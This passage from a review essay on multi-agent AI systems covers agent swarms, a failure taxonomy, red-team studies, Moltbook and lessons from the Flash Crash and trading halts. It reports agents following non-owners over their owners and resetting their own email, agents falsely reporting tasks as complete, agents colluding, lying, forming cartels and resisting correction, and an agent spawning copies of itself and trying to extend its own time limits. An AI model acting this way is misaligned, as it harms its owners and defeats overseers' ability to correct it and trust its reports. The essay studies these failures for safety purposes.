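Their locks worked differently, though. Cursor's agents all needed the same lock, on the shared file. If each agent needs to hold the lock for a share $s$ of its working time, the team can do no more work than $1/s$ agents that never have to wait. When $s$ is a third, a team of 20 or 200 can do no more than three such agents. In the compiler project, every task had its own lock, so agents didn't have to wait for one another. That works only while there are enough separate tasks for all the agents, which is consistent with the trouble with the kernel.

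The compiler's tests also gave the agents a long list of small jobs and a way to check when each was done. Cursor's early instructions to implement web standards were so vague that agents spent their time on obscure features. Even so, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, points out that the browser and the compiler each had a simple criterion of success, which most real software lacks. The two projects are not a good guide to software whose quality depends on taste.

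Carlini also did part of a planner's job himself. He improved the tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake, gave some agents special roles, and found a way to divide up the kernel. An orchestrator could have stopped sixteen agents from fixing the same bug, but without a similar way to divide the work, fifteen of them would have had nothing to do.

The models may have mattered too. Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after Cursor's first report. With its predecessor, Opus 4.5, he had produced a working compiler, but it could not compile any large real project. Cursor changed its models and prompts as well as its structure, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them.

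Cursor's experience is therefore good evidence against a single shared lock, and some evidence against leaving hard tasks without an owner. It is much weaker evidence about flat teams in general. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is somewhere in the middle, because agents duplicate work and drift when there is too little, and the system becomes fragile when there is too much.

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software" and describes a newer Cursor system, which tried to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone. *Cursor Agent Swarms* explains that the strongest models plan and cheaper ones carry out the tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts the system's speed at 1,000 commits a second, 3,600 times the browser project's peak.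 It also reports a failure that Cursor calls "split-brain design", in which two planners clash without knowing it. So planners can have the same trouble coordinating as equal workers do. Anthropic's later game-building groups did allow a direct comparison, in which putting one agent in charge made little difference.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks (ready-made software for running teams of agents). Most of the tasks involved programming or mathematics. Six experts read about 150 of the records and identified 14 types of failure, which an AI model then used to label the full collection. In a test, 83% of the failures the model marked matched the experts' labels, and it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked.

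| Group | Types of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%); ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); stepping outside a role (1.5%) | 44% |
| Dealings between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); guessing instead of asking (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.85%) | 32% |
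| Checking | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) | 24% |

These shares reflect the collection more than agent teams in general. At least three quarters of the runs come from three of the frameworks, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind today's. Cemri and colleagues also didn't label any single-agent runs. An agent working alone can also ignore requirements, repeat steps and act against its own reasoning, and these make up 41% of the failures.

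Five of the seven frameworks already have a hierarchy or a supervisor at the centre of a star network, so hierarchy doesn't prevent all the failures in the table. More hierarchy would probably help most with deciding when to stop. Agents that don't notice they have finished, or that stop too early, account for about 19% of the failures, and giving one agent the final say could reduce both.

Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the reviewing agents to look harder for unusual cases. ChatDev then solved 11 of 32 programming tasks, up from 8. In another version, the agents kept revising the work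 until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews, and ChatDev solved 13. Both changes gave a senior agent more authority and also added checking, so the effects of the two can't be separated. With only 32 tasks, chance could also explain the gains.

Their test on mathematics problems suggests that checking the work may matter more than giving one agent the authority to end the discussion. With GPT-4o, the original team of two agents reached 84.3% accuracy. A team of three in which only a verifier could end the discussion reached 88.8%, and the original team reached 89.0% with a checking step added to its prompt. With the older GPT-4, the revised prompt improved accuracy, but the three-agent team made no reliable difference.

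Some other failures would still happen under a stricter hierarchy. To catch an agent that acts against its own reasoning, a supervisor has to check the action, and faulty or missing checks already make up 17% of the failures. A supervisor also depends on what its agents report. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone service didn't tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing.

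Changing a team's structure can also replace one failure with another. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT, which passes work along an assembly line, with the same model on 100 programming tasks each:

| Runs with each failure, out of 100 | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated finished steps | 96 | 35 |
| Didn't recognise that the task was complete | 94 | 3 |
| Stopped too early | 1 | 47 |
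| Checked too little or not at all | 16 | 51 |
| Checked incorrectly | 12 | 32 |

The assembly line almost eliminated the failure to recognise a finished task, but its teams often stopped too early and checked their work badly. (The frameworks differ in more than structure. ChatDev, for instance, has separate phases for testing and review.)

Each of these teams worked for a single user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the list of failures comes from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. It adds failures that arise only when agents have separate principals or private information. Some failures on the original list, such as restarting a conversation, have no counterpart in that setting.

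### Who may instruct an agent

An agent that other people can contact must be able to tell whose instructions to follow. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested this in February 2026 with six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had email, a chat service, long-term memory and a virtual machine on which it could run any command and edit any of its files, including its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to find their weaknesses.

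Every agent had an owner with authority over it, and anyone else who could reach it was a "non-owner" without that authority. But the agents repeatedly did what non-owners asked, even when this harmed the owner.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent she didn't own to keep a secret. The agent revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and she asked it to delete the email containing the secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it offered to reset its local email program, which it called the "nuclear" option. It did so after she approved. The agent lost access to its mail and never properly verified that the secret was gone.

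The agent asked for confirmation twice before the reset, but it asked the researcher who wanted the email deleted when it should have asked its owner. Requiring an agent to get approval for drastic actions therefore protects the owner only if the approval has to come from the owner.

The software must also be able to tell who its user is. Some people got agents to accept a false identity, since a name shown in a chat doesn't prove who is typing. An agent that anyone can email needs a much narrower definition of its user than the Knight Institute's, which includes anyone who makes a request. Agents also passed unsafe practices on to each other, so a non-owner's influence on one agent could spread to others.

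In several cases, an agent told its owner that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't. An owner or orchestrator that reads only the agents' reports would miss this.

Shapira and colleagues chose conditions in which failures were likely. They used OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal assistant, whose makers advise against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly. The researchers say they wanted to show that such weaknesses exist, not to estimate how common they are. To estimate that, they would have had to count the requests that agents handled well and repeat the same requests with stricter permissions.

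The agents sometimes misused their freedom but mostly made little use of it. They could schedule their own work but rarely did, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even when their owners told them to act independently. The business owners in the simulated tourist town were similarly slow to use their powers.

### A social network for agents

Thousands of OpenClaw agents also met on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in January 2026 and is supposed to be for AI agents only. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from about the first 40 days of the site.

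Nobody assigned tasks or roles on Moltbook, but the agents had some direction. After joining, an agent downloaded a checklist from the site's server, at first every few hours and later every 30 minutes, and worked through it.

The site had 5,400 communities, but 63% of posts went to one called "general", the only community named in the posting examples in the site's instructions. Of the 863 communities with enough posts to measure, only 12 kept to a particular subject, and the travel community had no posts about travel. About 91% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3% of links between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

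Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the network's first three and a half days and found some features familiar from human networks. A few agents did much of the posting, and on average fewer than three links separated any two agents. But 34% of the messages were exact copies of popular templates. Agents with few rules can evidently form a network whose overall structure resembles a human one while having very little conversation.

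It is hard to say how much of this was the agents' own doing. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the timing of posts. An agent left to itself checks the site on a schedule, whereas a person can tell it to post at any moment. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li calculated

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}.$$

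Li took a value below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was acting autonomously, and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous, 54.8% were under human influence, and the other 29.9% were unclear.

The method can misclassify autonomous agents as unclear. An agent may check the site on time but decide not to post. If it posts at random on a share $p$ of its visits, its CoV is $\sqrt{1-p}$, so an agent that posts on half of them scores 0.71 and counts as unclear even if no human is involved. The site's 44-hour shutdown and the change in how often agents checked in also disrupted their timing. The method can also misclassify human-directed agents as autonomous, because an owner can tell an agent what to post and still let it post on schedule.

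Some agents seemed to found a religion, claim to be conscious or declare themselves enemies of humanity, and their posts attracted worldwide attention. Li traced six viral topics and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, often less than a second apart. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

It is also unclear how many people were behind the agents. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every linked account on the social network X controlled one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*,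 argue that public posts alone are not enough to determine how far the agents made their own decisions.

Moltbook changed its instructions six times during the 40 days, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour before and after each change. They conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance doesn't. This seems similar to the difference between the enforced rules and the written constitution in the simulated market, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

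One change limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Actions other than posting accounted for nearly all of the drop, falling from about 29 per agent to fewer than one. The 20-comment limit can't explain such a large fall. Commenting was collapsing across the site at the time, dropping from a peak of 2.2 million comments a day to fewer than 10,000 a day about a week later.

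The evidence about guidance is also limited. When the site turned its advice about upvoting into an explicit instruction in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

Another change was an instruction to agents not to post cryptocurrency promotions in the "general" community. Zerhoudi and colleagues count this as a hard constraint, although it was a sentence in an instruction file. The number of cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts also fell, by about 79%. The rule didn't apply to those other posts, so they are a rough comparison group. Compared with them, the rule made little difference to the number of cryptocurrency posts.

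## Incidents in automated markets and among AI agents

Moltbook has existed only since January 2026, but independent trading programs have interacted in stock and futures markets for far longer. These programs belong to rival firms and react faster than any person can follow. Exchanges and regulators set limits on them and have revised those limits after serious failures. Much of what is known about these failures comes from incident reports, which can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens, because investigators rarely study the days when similar programs met similar conditions and nothing went wrong.

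### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the crash to the E-Mini. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Traders were already nervous about European debt that day, and standing orders to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

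At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and completed the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used both human traders and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

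Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade rapidly and avoid holding large positions. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by about 3%. With few other buyers left, their programs began trading the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in those few seconds.

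All this reselling counted as volume under the fund's rule. Nine percent of 27,000 is about 2,400, so the rule required the fund to sell that many more contracts, although the fast traders had absorbed only 200. Each program's rule makes sense by itself, since selling in proportion to volume usually avoids swamping a market, and holding few contracts limits a trading firm's losses. Together, the two rules meant that frantic reselling led the fund to sell more.

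At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction had set a new price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery didn't depend on the sale ending. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return, though a price more than 5% lower might have attracted them anyway.

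By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had limits that stopped them from trading when prices moved too far. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, reports that firms had hit their risk and loss limits and weren't sure their price data were right. So many firms pulled back to protect themselves that some shares had hardly any buyers left. Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose more than 25% in five minutes.

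Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Those prices came from "stub quotes", placeholder offers that firms posted only because they were required to always quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

### Disputes about the cause

The size of the fund's sale alone can't explain the crash, since traders had carried out two sales at least as large in the previous 12 months without a comparable crash. Berman also points out that the fund sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, when the price was already recovering. But the sale was large enough to matter during the fall. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, and those who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000. The fund's program sold 35,000 in that time, more than the difference of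 about 30,000.

The role of high-frequency traders in the crash is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every regular E-Mini trade during market hours on that day and the three days before, and found that these traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. The combined holdings of high-frequency traders and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Someone who had watched the high-frequency programs only on ordinary days would therefore have seen the same behaviour, with no sign that it could be dangerous.

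Other researchers disagree about whether the fund's orders were designed to trade immediately. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that none were, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were. In 2015, US authorities also charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-Mini orders that he didn't intend to execute, and the CFTC alleged that these contributed to the crash. The sequence of events is fairly clear, but it is uncertain how much each step contributed.

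### Price bands and trading halts

Berman compares the uncoordinated pauses to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people can't see. The SEC's first remedy was a common pause for any large company's share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. A more elaborate system, called "limit up-limit down", later replaced it. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how it works:

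1. Software calculates a reference price for each share, which is its average price over the past five minutes.
2. It sets a price band around the reference price and blocks trades outside it. For shares above $3, the band is usually 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for the rest.
3. If the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid to buy rises to the top, a 15-second "limit state" begins.
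4. If nobody fills or cancels the orders at the limit within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

This is autonomy within enforced limits. Traders choose what to trade, when and at what price until they reach a limit, and even then they usually resolve the situation themselves without a halt. Of the 97,195 limit states in 2025, only 11.1% led to a five-minute halt.

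Because the reference price moves, the bands limit the speed of a fall but not its total size. If a share loses 1% a minute and trades at a steady pace, it stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average and never reaches a 5% band, even though it loses about a quarter of its value in half an hour. The system allows such a fall because the company may really be worth less.

A second set of limits stops the whole stock market after a large fall in a single day. In the Flash Crash, the index that then triggered these halts fell by about 9%, just short of the 10% threshold. The *Federal Register* (2021) contains a filing by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) that shows how often the thresholds have changed:

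| Adopted | Falls that stopped trading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | No halts |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | First halt in October 1997, after a fall of only 4.5% |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | No halt in the Flash Crash |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | Four halts in March 2020 |

The limits of 1988 and 1997 also became stricter as share prices rose, since a fixed number of points was a smaller percentage of a higher index. The exchanges have set their thresholds mostly by trial and error, with only a few severe falls to learn from.

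### When the halts became part of the problem

On 24 August 2015, share prices plunged as the US market opened. The most heavily traded S&P 500 fund was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. but had risen above its opening price by 9:40, according to *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, a research note by SEC staff. The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts that day, InvestmentNews reported in *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in only 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. About 80% of all exchange-traded products had no halts.

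The price of a fund usually stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They need to know what both are worth and be able to trade them. But by 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, and trading in many funds was halted repeatedly. *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, from Markets Media, quotes the SEC's chair acknowledging that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

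The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) measured the spreads of three funds that follow the S&P 500. A spread is the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept. One fund was halted twice, and between the halts its spread rose to more than 250 times its usual size. The other two funds' spreads were only about six times as wide as usual. All three own much the same shares, so the value of their holdings can't explain the difference. The halts may have made the difference larger, but a fund is also more likely to be halted if its trading is already disorderly.

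The same analysis covers 462 funds, and 90 of them had at least one halt. Of those 90, 16 had one halt, 50 had more than four, and one had 11. A fund's price therefore often failed to settle, either because the five-minute pause was too short or because the reopening was too poorly organised. Nadig (2015) notes in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, so the bands often delayed a recovery.

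WisdomTree's *ETFs reflecting on August 24 one year on* argues that the repeated halts kept traders from agreeing on what the shares were worth. WisdomTree's fund of Japanese shares traded normally even though the Tokyo exchange was closed, because traders could work from the closing prices. The company sells such funds, so it has an interest in blaming the halts. Missing prices can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund of companies listed on Nasdaq, where all shares opened on time, traded at as deep a discount as the S&P 500 fund that was halted twice.

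Even a strictly enforced limit fails if the system measures the wrong thing. A halt of the whole market might have helped, but the index that triggers it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't yet opened on their main exchange. The index therefore fell by only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold, while actual trades at the time showed the same shares down 8%.

The exchanges later changed the rules for individual shares. Previously, the day's first reference price could be the midpoint between the opening bid and offer, which Global X, another fund company, notes could put the bands in the wrong place. For example, if a fund worth $24 opened with a bid of $15 and an offer of $25, the midpoint would be $20, and a 5% band from $19 to $21 would block trades at the fund's real value. If no trade takes place at the opening, the first reference price is now the previous day's closing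 price. The exchanges also removed the periods in which shares could trade without bands, and standardised how trading restarts after a halt.

### Whether halts calm a market

The main recent evidence on market-wide trading halts comes from four days in March 2020. On each day, fear of COVID-19 drove the S&P 500 down by 7%, which triggered a 15-minute halt. A group of exchanges and industry advisers studied the halts, and the NYSE adopted its conclusions in the *Federal Register* filing. After trading resumed, prices soon became about as steady as on other days that spring, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm.

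No one can know what would have happened on those days without a halt. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, normally the most volatile part of the day, so prices would probably have steadied later anyway. The exchanges were also judging a system they run themselves.

A halt could also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. The group found no evidence of this in 2020. It pointed out that the index kept falling after the halts, to between 8% and 12% below the previous day's close, and so didn't seem drawn to the 7% or 13% thresholds. But where prices go after a halt is weak evidence of whether traders rushed to sell before it. The halt on 18 March is a better test, because prices fell for about two hours before reaching the 7% threshold. In the last few minutes before that halt, most kinds of shares had about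 as many orders at the best prices as in January, which doesn't suggest a rush to sell. However, prices were more volatile than usual, and this evidence comes from only one day.

A committee that advised the SEC in 2016 cited some evidence from China that selling intensified as the market neared a 7% limit, because traders wanted to get out before it closed. In the US in October 1997, the second threshold closed the market for the rest of the day, and the filing suggests this may have added to the selling after the first halt. The threat of a long closure may therefore cause a rush to sell that the threat of a 15-minute pause doesn't. The group drew no conclusion about the current 20% threshold, which would also close the market for the day, because the market has never come close to it.

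The evidence for tighter limits is weaker still. In 2023, the exchanges proposed narrower price bands for about 2,000 less heavily traded funds. They argued that the bands would have protected investors from bad prices, because prices usually recovered after the trades that the bands would have blocked. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) rejects the proposal, partly because the exchanges had compared each trade's price with the later midpoint between bid and offer. For example, if someone sells at a bid of $9 while the offer is $11, and neither quote changes, this method would still count a $1 recovery because the midpoint is $10.

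When the exchanges compared midpoints with midpoints, one measure of how often prices bounced back dropped from 74% to 52%, little better than chance. Other measures stayed above 60%, but about 20 of the funds accounted for 80% of the shares traded, so even those results are weak evidence about the other funds. The SEC concluded that narrower bands might interrupt trading in many funds when their value had really changed.

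### From safe agents to safe groups

In the Flash Crash, limits that protected individual firms didn't protect the market as a whole. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws a similar conclusion about AI agents. It discusses two incidents that became public in August 2026, one with OpenAI's agents and one with Anthropic's. In both, agents that were meant to work separately during security tests coordinated and took harmful actions outside the tests.

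Anderson infers that safety often doesn't carry over from single agents to groups. A group may resist correction or be hard to monitor even if each member accepts correction and is easy to monitor, and it may have dangerous abilities that no member has alone. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can resist it collectively. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. Groups aren't always worse, however. In the open discussions that Pappu and colleagues studied, the habit of compromising limited the damage that one saboteur could do. A developer who has tested only single agents can't know whether a group will behave better or worse than they did.

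Training agents to handle this is hard because fixing one problem may cause another. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents. After Anthropic trained a model to resist hostile agents, the model lied and formed cartels in a simulated business contest, much as the sellers in the pricing experiments colluded.

Anderson calls his claims about the OpenAI incident somewhat speculative. The company had turned off its monitoring for those tests and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. It isn't clear how much safety training the models had received, and outside investigations were still under way when he wrote. The agents may also have influenced each other less than it seems. Those that found the others were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged behaviour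 that had already begun.

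## Published design guidance and what it rests on

A company that can't test every combination of agents in advance can turn to published guidance, but most of it gives good reasons for the limits it recommends and few measurements of whether they work. In August 2026, Gradient Institute published *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a long catalogue of possible controls written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The catalogue doesn't prescribe any of them, because the right choice depends on how much harm a failure could do, and it doesn't commit the government to anything.

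### One owner, several owners or no common authority

The Australian framework has three tiers, which depend on how much governance any two interacting agents are sure to have in common:

1. Singular governance: one organisation governs all the agents and can change or stop any of them.
2. Federated governance: several organisations run agents in a shared environment, under rules that they have agreed on or that a platform sets.
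3. Open environments: agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure, and no authority governs them all.

A system can change tiers without its owner noticing. A customer-service agent designed to talk to people leaves the first tier as soon as a customer has an AI agent contact it.

When all the agents have one owner, that owner can apply every control itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* ranks structured handoffs among the most valuable controls. In a structured handoff, agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In the paper's example, a contractor asks for a trip to Sydney, and one agent describes the request to another without mentioning the departure airport or the class of travel. The second agent guesses and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields would have made the second agent stop and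 ask. Other controls include rechecking an agent's permissions before each important action and inserting known errors into work sent to human reviewers for approval, to test whether they catch them.

Forms are no longer enough when the agents have several owners. One company may use "deadline" for the day goods leave the warehouse and another for the day they arrive. Neither can inspect or switch off the other's agents. The framework therefore adds controls that the owners must share, such as common definitions, joint tests, verified identities, signed logs and a delay before deals become final.

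Some of these controls have to apply to everyone, because companies whose agents collude make more money and so have little reason to install safeguards against collusion voluntarily. The framework cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms.

In open environments, a company can restrict an agent's job and tools so tightly that the agent can do little harm whoever it meets. Or the company can give the agent more freedom and have it look for other agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on infrastructure that barely exists. For instance, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents.

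The framework draws on published research and conversations with industry, which provide better evidence for the problems than for the remedies. It cites E. Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This is a good reason to expect shared errors, and the framework suggests mixing models to reduce them.

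But one of its own cases shows that mixing may achieve little. In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file named after the list, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

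The evidence is thinnest for the controls that several owners would share. Even internally, the companies consulted rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, so they have little experience with such controls. Companies also tend to keep their failures private.

### Limiting actions instead of reasoning

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give simpler advice in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report on agents with a single owner. A designer should limit what an agent can do instead of trying to perfect how it thinks. They take this principle from managing people. A company decides who may authorise payment for an investment but doesn't try to control how its analysts reason about it.

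The 2026 framework describes where the analogy fails. Agents can act too fast for a person to step in, many copies of one agent can share the same flaw, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter them. Limits on actions are less affected by these differences than most management practices are, because a blocked payment stays blocked whether or not the agent fears the consequences. Experiments with enforced rules also support such limits, at least when the rules cover every harmful action.

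Reid and colleagues' main practical case is the AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues built to carry out research on its own and ran with few restrictions. In one run it kept starting new copies of itself until someone intervened, and in another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage by saving its progress at every step. When its experiments took too long, it sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster. Caps on processes, storage and time, kept where the agent couldn't edit them, would have contained all three problems.

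The case shows why such caps are useful but hard to choose in advance. The developers discovered several of these problems only by watching the system run. Reid and colleagues accept that the number of possible failures grows quickly with an agent's freedom, and recommend monitoring as well as limits.

The 2026 framework goes further and suggests reading agents' reasoning for signs of collusion, because restrictions on their actions may not catch it. A company can do this without trying to control the reasoning, but it shouldn't use what it finds to train the agents, since that could teach them to hide their plans.

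### Who may change the rules

Dochkina proposes dividing the power to change limits into three rings. Humans alone control the innermost ring, which contains the mission, the values and the agents' right to sit out a task. The middle ring contains standards, such as performance measures and audits, and the system can propose changes for humans to approve. In the outer ring, the system sets its own procedures, such as batch sizes and thresholds, and tests alternatives against each other.

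Dochkina calls this a theoretical model and leaves testing it to future work. She justifies it by her finding that agents did best when they worked in a fixed order and chose their own roles. However, none of the four protocols she compared let agents change a procedure. The order in which agents work is a procedure, and the experimenter fixed it in the most successful protocol. If anything, her finding supports letting the designer set an important procedure, whereas the rings would let the system set it.

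It can also be unclear which ring a rule belongs in. A "threshold" could be a technical setting or the amount an agent may spend without approval. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, offers a way to decide, as part of a research agenda for agents that run buildings. Some rules should be harder to change than others. A rule belongs in this protected group if

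$$\text{worst harm if those present can change it} \;>\; \text{worst harm from rigidity and delay}.$$

The harm on the left typically falls on absent people, such as future tenants. A tenant's agent might be allowed to relax the agreed temperature range by one degree, but not to change the rule that sets that limit.

Ghoroghi also proposes that independent software check each command and refuse any that breaks a rule. The criterion comes from political economy, and the idea of blocking unsafe commands comes from control engineering, where it is well established. Nobody has tested the two together in a building with many agents that belong to different owners. The checking software could reliably block a command, but it couldn't guarantee the temperature because it would rely on a model of the building.

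### Separating agents from the human economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper led by Tomašev of Google DeepMind, proposes restricting the market in which agents operate. It calls a group of agents that trade and coordinate with each other a "sandbox economy", and discusses how permeable the boundary with the human economy should be. A sealed boundary prevents a crash inside the sandbox from spreading to the human economy. But a closed sandbox may be less useful, as Marginal Revolution's *Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025) points out. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that unless someone intervenes, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

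*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes four layers of defence: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The concern is that a network of specialised agents could match the full range of human abilities before any single agent does. In the proposed market, agents would get outside data only through approved interfaces. Humans would check agents' code, payments and messages before these affected the outside world.

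They expect the layers to work well together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. As with agents that vote, using the same AI model for trading and monitoring would make shared failures more likely.

The plan is based on an analogy with human markets and on reasoning about agent networks much larger than today's. The Flash Crash, which spread from one futures contract to individual shares, supports the concern behind the plan. But stock exchanges have repeatedly had to revise their safeguards, so the first version of an agent market would probably need revision too.

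### Critics that can't enforce

The economic-theory system *pAI-Econ-claude* is a working example of deliberately narrow autonomy. Its agents decide how to carry out a step but not whether to run. Nine of its checks, called gates, each look for a particular kind of error, such as a gap in a proof, but are only advisory. The researcher decides whether to return to an earlier stage, edit the work, stop, or overrule the gate and record the reason.

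Zhu, Wang and Zhang, who built the system, limited the gates' power because each gate is a language model and can make the same kinds of error it checks for. A "pass" therefore means only that the gate found no such error. They scheduled human checkpoints where a mistake would be hard to undo. The strictest one comes when the researcher chooses the equilibrium concept, because every later result depends on that choice.

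Unlike the other proposals, this one comes with a test of the whole design. The developers gave the system and an ordinary AI assistant the same five tasks, and both used the same model on each task. A human economist and an AI model then compared the resulting papers without knowing which was which. Both preferred the system's paper on four tasks and the assistant's on one.

The system did best on a task that falsely described the US candy market as a monopoly. The assistant based its model on this false claim. The system's reality check flagged the error, the researcher confirmed it, and the system modelled two competing firms instead. The system lost on a task about education and household registration in China. It reduced the problem to a simple threshold, leaving out much of what the assistant had covered, and its checks missed the most serious formal errors.

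The test is too small to support firm conclusions. If the two methods were equally good, the system would still win at least four of five comparisons about 19% of the time. The system also used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the developers' usage allowance as the assistant did and received more help from experts. The comparison was with an ordinary assistant, so it can't show whether a team of agents with more freedom would have done better or worse. Testing the limits on autonomy would require changing only the agents' freedom while keeping the same agents, gates and human help.

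### Purchasing agents and suppliers' agents

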